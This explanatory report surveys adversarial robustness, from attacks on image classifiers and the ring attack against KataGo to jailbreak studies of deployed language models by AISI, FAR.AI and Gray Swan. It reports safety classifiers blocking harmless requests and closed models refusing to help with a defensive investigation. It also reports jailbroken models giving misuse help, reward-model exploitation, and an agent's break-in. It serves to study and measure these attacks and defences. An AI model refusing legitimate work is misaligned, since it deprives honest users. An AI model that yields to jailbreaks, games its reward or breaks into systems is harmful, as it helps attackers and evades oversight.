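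Reaching the ceiling by scale alone is impractical. The network that set the 2024 record took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to train. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

To find out what the last 10% consists of, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. On average, they labelled about 64% correctly. If they also labelled every image the network got right correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, almost the same as the predicted ceiling.

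Many of the images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of four judges (the three people and the language model GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like a different kind of object, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and human accuracy to 96.5%.

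The result depends measurably on whose label counts as correct. The attack also spoiled about 7% of the test images, which weakens the assumption that such small changes never alter what a photograph shows.

The agreement between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The first is extrapolated from networks with robust accuracy below 75% to a scale about a billion times larger. The second comes from three members of the research team, who were tested against an attack designed to fool a network. Attacks designed to fool people might lower the human figure.

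Still, if roughly ten of the attacker's 25 points come from images that nobody could label correctly, better training could recover at most the other 15. The theorems on geometry do not seem to rule out a gain of that size. The best error set that Mahloujifar and colleagues found in 2019 had a robust error of 29%, and trained networks already have a lower one.

### Defences that failed

The leaderboard shows a steady rise but omits most of what researchers tried. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from about 2024, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, gave the example of a defence that had appeared that year at a leading security conference. The defended network classified 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its accuracy rose to 100% on the images tested under the attack its designers supplied. An attack should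 not improve accuracy, so Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Carlini can usually tell within two days whether an image defence works, yet designers keep missing the attacks that break their own defences. Four published defences on RobustBench have a robust accuracy below 1.5%.

Small overestimates of robustness are harder to notice. MeanSparse, an add-on from 2024, replaces small variations in a network's internal signals with their average. This makes parts of the network flat, so the gradient there is zero and can't guide an ordinary gradient attack. An adaptive attack replaces the flat parts with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. The table gives robust accuracy for three networks on RobustBench.

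| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, standard attack | With it, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2023 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2024 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

All three apparent gains were small losses, but Bunzel's 2026 survey still gives the higher figure, 75.3%, as the record.

RobustBench excludes defences that add randomness or run an optimisation for each input. Huang and colleagues explain that adaptive attacks often break these defences and that testing them properly takes a lot of computation. One such defence uses a diffusion model to clean each image before the network sees it. These failures do not contradict the theorems on randomised classifiers, which concern well-chosen mixtures of classifiers, not arbitrary added noise. Adaptive attacks cannot break a certified defence within its certified radius,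 but Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often do worse than adversarial training against actual attacks.

### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The rules determine who has won, so nobody has to judge whether an attack was valid. Because Go is a finite game and both players see the whole board, a best possible strategy exists, although nobody can compute it. When a program loses a position it should have won, the cause must be how it learned or a lack of computing power.

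KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search looks ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. These opponents could query KataGo's network on any position but not see its parameters.

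The first opponent needed 20 days of computation on a single graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack, and the opponent then lost 1,000 games out of 1,000.

Wang and colleagues trained a second opponent against the repaired program for 2,223 processor-days, or 14% of the processor time used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. The opponent won every game when KataGo played without search, and 97% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten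 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the opponent won 72% of 50 games.

The opponent plays Go so poorly that it loses to human amateurs. But a Go expert on the team learned the trick from its games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The computation needed to find an attack therefore matters less than it first appears, because once one group has found the attack, everyone else can copy it.

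A plausible explanation is that the attacker violates PAC learning's assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. KataGo trained on positions from games against itself, and the attacker steers the game towards positions that almost never occur in those games.

### Three attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings to start 0.08% of its training games. The original opponent soon stopped winning. After another 1,155 processor-days of training, the opponent won 47% of games against the new version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move.

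Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. One was a later version of KataGo with much more of this training. Another put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The table shows how new attackers did against these two defences.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computation, as a share of the defender's |
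|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | Variant of the ring attack | 92% | 8% |
| Training on ring positions | "Gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | Continuation of the earlier attackers | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | Separately trained ring attack | 81% | under 5% |

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The ring attack beat this program too, so convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

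Search partly protected KataGo. When it examined 65,536 positions per move, the best attackers won 56% of games against a version from May 2024 and 42% against the version with nine rounds of training.

Each round of training worked against the attacks it used, and with a modest amount of search, KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers. But it did not learn a general defence against the ring attack. Human players find the variants much alike and about equally easy to stop, whereas KataGo seemed to need separate training for each. Nine rounds of training were not enough, and Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro's limit on the number of successful attacks is far too high to be useful for a network of this size.

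### Steady progress or a decade of failure?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take the pessimistic view in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They call small pixel changes a "toy" problem, with a clear goal, a bounded attacker and a simple measure of success. They point out that it remains largely unsolved after a decade, which they blame partly on careless evaluations. They argue that if researchers cannot make progress on a problem this well defined, there is little hope for vaguer ones.

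*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that did much of the Go research, draws a similar conclusion from both images and Go. Its authors knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. They gave a 35% chance that nobody would ever solve the problem, even if solving it only meant preventing catastrophic exploits. They also acknowledged that defences had made attacks harder and that more capable systems are often more robust.

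There are also good reasons for optimism. The attacker's success rate on CIFAR-10 has fallen by more than half while accuracy on unaltered images has risen, and some of the remaining successful attacks involve images that people cannot label either. Carlini suggested that the problem may be too hard, since the attacker sees the entire network and can change any pixel. In Go, Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more computation for each percentage point of win rate against the retrained KataGo than against the original. They thought that much more adversarial training might make attacks computationally impractical, but later attacks used only 5% to 26% as much computation as the defender, so this was still a long way off in 2024.

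The pessimists are right that skill does not bring robustness by itself. An ordinary network labels 95% of photographs correctly but none after an attack, and KataGo could beat any professional but lost to a trick that amateurs can learn to stop. Their argument is weaker as a prediction, because new training methods on CIFAR-10 improved robustness more than extra computation alone would have, and no theorem implies that the remaining gap is permanent. Go is more worrying, because a flawless strategy exists and the defenders knew exactly which weakness they were trying to remove.

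## What do deployed language models show?

Developers can make deployed language models much harder to attack, but no model has been shown to withstand a patient expert. By late 2025, British government testers had broken the safeguards of every system they tried, although the best-defended ones took hours of expert work instead of minutes. In July 2026, two of four leading models withstood 1,500 ready-made attacks, while the other two were broken for less than $300. A model's resistance seems to depend mainly on how much work its developer has put into safeguards, and very little on how capable the model is.

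### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, pays experts to pose as attackers and try to extract answers that a developer's policies forbid. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of forbidden request. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

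The effort needed to break a model's safeguards rose sharply in at least one case. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

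Two systems are too few to establish a rate of progress. The ratio also depends partly on the known weakness in the first system, because fixing it might have raised the ten-minute figure considerably. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. Biology is one of the subjects that developers defend most heavily, and AISI found that models were often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. Models also answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

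AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* said the institute aimed to publish regular editions, but its website still featured the first in October 2026. AISI's later results are similar. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

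### How FAR.AI put a price on jailbreaks

Expert hours are hard to compare between laboratories, because experts differ. FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind much of the Go research, instead ran the same attacks against models from four developers. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

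The team tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

1. They tried each attack on eight requests and kept it if at least four succeeded.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 different requests and kept those that succeeded on at least 12.
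3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests in the domain and called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 54, or 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
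| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The average cost is the amount spent running the random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they yielded. For Grok, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each come to about $3,650. The calculation assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so it leaves out the work of building one.

The expert's attacks were universal far more often than the random ones, but both mostly exploited the same weak points. The success rates of the two kinds of attack had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model. Developers can therefore use low-effort random testing to find where a model is weak, though it greatly understates what a skilled attacker could do there.

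Half of the 360 requests stated a malicious purpose openly, and the other half asked for dangerous technical details without giving a reason. Without a jailbreak, models refused nearly all of the openly malicious requests. Once jailbroken, they answered these almost as readily as the technical ones, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave. A model's refusals in ordinary use are therefore a poor guide to its behaviour under attack, just as ordinary error is a poor guide to robust error.

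### Two ways to calculate the cost

An attacker needs only one working jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated how much effort it would take, on average, to find the first. They assume the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise tests it on about 100 to check that it is reliable. The estimate also allows for near-duplicates. If ten successful attacks are all versions of one trick, a random search is less likely to find any of them than if they exploited ten separate weaknesses.

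With this method, the cost was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Neither had a universal jailbreak in biology. An attacker who skipped the quick check and gave every candidate the long test would pay far more, up to $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini.

The headline figure of under $300 for Gemini is thus an average over the jailbreaks found in all domains, and the estimated cost of a first jailbreak is above $300 in each domain. The difference is larger for Grok in the cyber domain, where *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a price of $24 but the estimate for a first jailbreak is $206. These dollar amounts are useful mainly for comparing models. The ranking stayed the same each time Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind their estimate.

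### What it means that two models held

None of the 1,500 attacks was universal in any domain against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The same was true of their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either of the newer models, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200.

This figure comes from a standard argument about rare events. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail. If 0.3% of all possible attacks worked, the chance of this happening would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. We can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% work. If so, an attacker who picks at random would need more than 330 tries on average to find one that works. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each attack gives a minimum for the expected cost of finding a working one.

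The price is a lower limit that depends on the size of the test. The same $14,200 appears for every model and domain where the test found no universal jailbreak, including Grok and Gemini in biology. A model that would cost $15,000 to break and one that would cost $15 million could both get this result. The limit also applies only to someone who searches the same pool of attacks in the same way.

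A model counted as resisting attack may still have given some harmful answers. An attack that succeeded on three of the first eight requests was dropped, although that might be enough for someone who wants a single recipe. Such a strict standard for a successful attack makes sense for measuring whether an attacker can get reliable help with a long project, but it is less useful for measuring the risk from one answer.

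The scoring was also strict. Three automated judges had to agree that an answer complied with the request, was relevant to it and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. People checked 600 answers from the preliminary tests and found that the judges wrongly reported success in 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones, including a third of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would have scored about 67%, below the 75% bar. Grok's and Gemini's clean records in biology may therefore partly reflect the scoring. This is less of a concern for Claude and GPT, since people read 200 answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks.

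### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance and did not test attackers who read a model's response, change the attack and try again, partly because running such a search for every request would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. *The Attacker Moves Second* found in October 2025 that attacks adapted to each defence defeated most of the published defences it tested.

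This explains how two models withstood FAR.AI's test when AISI had found jailbreaks in every system. AISI's experts spend hours adapting to one target. Gleave, who has also led tests of this kind, estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Timm and colleagues therefore describe their test as a minimum standard. A model that fails it lacks protections that other developers already use, but passing does not show that a model is secure.

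AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts that Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and that the US government restricted it three days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, addressed the jailbreak and restored the model on July 1. FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later and found nothing. An attacker had therefore jailbroken the model before the fixed attacks failed against it, but Anthropic could repair it because it ran on Anthropic's own servers.

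More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are. In a November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt on a model had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 230 attempts for an even chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra, but only six for Nemotron.

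Real attackers, however, differ in skill. Gray Swan's contest figures cover 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people to break 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 people, roughly a quarter, broke a model. An average success rate therefore overstates the danger from most attackers and understates it from the best.

Gray Swan also runs fixed tests on new models. A single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance on biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the chances were 5.7% and 6.2%. Both models did slightly worse on biology, whereas Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on biology in FAR.AI's test. The two tests used different models, requests and definitions of success, so these results don't show that biological safeguards have declined.

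### Do more capable models resist better?

AISI found only a weak relationship between models' capability and their resistance to attack, which suggests that defenders cannot simply wait for better models. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public contest. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that go into developing, testing and deploying them.

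In FAR.AI's comparison of two versions of Grok, the expert-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more, which suggests that the improvement came from work specific to biology. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers started with biology, and that safeguards take about a year of work before they are ready for use. The line between safe and dangerous requests is also clearer in biology than in a field like chemistry. Treaties list chemical weapons by name, so the sensitive knowledge is how to make them, and much of that is also ordinary industrial chemistry.

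Using more computation when answering seems to help the defender. Timm and colleagues report that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering, because they have more chance to notice that a request is suspicious. However, the model also spends this extra computation on honest requests. Gleave has found that even a jailbroken model usually writes openly in its reasoning about the harmful thing it is going to do, so a separate program can read the reasoning and stop the answer before the user sees it. This kind of monitoring is Gleave's first choice among the available defences.

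Capability can also help the attacker. AISI warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it can follow an exchange that its monitor does not understand. The theorems about filters rely on the same weakness. A more capable model is also more useful to an attacker once jailbroken. In one experiment, jailbreaking a model trained to refuse mathematics questions reduced its accuracy by up to 92%. Later research at Anthropic found that this "jailbreak tax" has almost vanished in newer models, so attackers get nearly the full benefit of each improvement.

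### What stronger safeguards cost honest users

Much of the burden of defence falls on legitimate users. Anthropic protects Fable 5 with safety classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. According to SecurityBrief UK, the model has a wider "safety margin" than earlier ones, so the classifiers may block harmless requests that they cannot clearly identify as safe. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system classified the question as biology and passed it to a less capable model.

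A wide margin is tolerable in biology, where few customers work near the dangerous topics, but it is much harder to maintain in cybersecurity. Gleave points out that writing a rootkit, a kind of malware that hides deep inside a computer, is not very different from writing an operating system driver, and that AI companies earn much of their money from coding. More computation cannot solve this problem, just as it cannot reveal whether a question comes from a nurse or a poisoner.

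Refusals can also hinder defensive work. When OpenAI investigated a break-in at the company Hugging Face by one of its own test agents, closed models refused to help with the analysis. The investigators had to use an openly released model, which an attacker could have used just as easily.

### Will exploitability persist as models improve?

FAR.AI's 2023 essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, argued that machine learning systems would probably remain exploitable for a long time. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms the world and a 45% chance that they would solve it only afterwards. One of its reasons was that ordinary software had become noticeably more secure over the years, while machine learning systems were still very easy to exploit.

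The essay's main concern was AI systems that help train other AI systems. In a common training method, people rate a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The first model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates certain bad answers, training will tend to find them, much as an attacker would. A plan for making AI safe could therefore fail even without a human attacker.

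A critic of this argument replied in an online discussion that the reward model only has to be right about the kinds of answer the first model currently gives, not about every possible answer. If people keep rating new answers, they will notice when training starts to exploit a flaw, and their ratings will correct it. On this view, poor robustness just means that training needs more human ratings. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so the problem should shrink as models improve.

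The main question is how many corrections the reward model needs. If it learns a general lesson from each one, a modest number may be enough. If every flaw needs its own correction, the number could grow exponentially, faster than companies could collect ratings. KataGo's defenders faced something close to the second case, since nine rounds of training against attacks did not produce a general defence. But Go programs are narrow, and a language model that already captures much of what people mean might generalise better.

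Jailbreaks may persist even if the critic is right about training. During training, one overrated answer does little damage, and people can inspect what the model produces. But someone who jailbreaks a chatbot may need only one answer, and if the success goes unreported, the developer gets none of the feedback that the critic's process depends on.

The data since 2023 support part of each position. AISI's weak correlation agrees with the essay's claim that capability alone does not bring robustness. But some deployed systems have become far harder to break, which the essay described as unlikely to happen quickly. Gleave, who believed for most of a decade that the problem was unsolvable, now thinks that defenders with the right technologies have the advantage in stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over a long exchange. The reason is that these attacks are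 more demanding than attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can fool a classifier with noise that nobody notices, but a jailbroken model has to understand the harmful request and keep helping through thousands of words without alerting any monitor.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which combine refusal training with separate checks on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The improvement therefore seems to have come not from more efficient learning but from something closer to the essay's proposal to design systems that stay safe even when some parts can be exploited. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 0.1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they all miss the same attacks. Gleave warns that monitors that read a model's internal signals can make failures more correlated,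 because several defences then depend on the same signals.

### Attackers with more time, and models anyone can download

These tests provide little evidence about attackers with much more time. FAR.AI ran its attacks in two separate weeks, and AISI's published times are for experts who succeeded within hours. Nobody has published a comparable test of what a well-funded group could do in a year. Gleave compares jailbreaks of the strongest models to "zero-days", software flaws that are valuable because the developer does not yet know about them. A group that had such a jailbreak would have good reason to keep it secret, so a lack of public jailbreaks is only weak evidence of security.

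An attacker can also avoid the best-defended models. If Fable 5 refuses to help with a chemical weapon, the attacker can try Grok 4.5, for which FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak in that domain would cost $102. Bans do not reliably prevent attackers from switching models in this way, because resellers offer cheap access to new accounts.

FAR.AI's leaderboard covered only closed models, which run on their developers' servers. When a developer releases a model's parameters, anyone can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitors that came with it. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI tests every leading open model and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. The most promising defence may be to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI has seen early evidence that this can work, but does not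 know how precisely the method can remove harmful abilities without removing useful ones.

Open models are also catching up. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Even perfect safeguards on a closed model would therefore keep a new cyber capability from attackers for only about four to seven months. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" because governments and companies can use it to strengthen their defences before the capability spreads. Some will need longer, and Gleave gives the example of hospitals, some of which take more than a year to install security updates.
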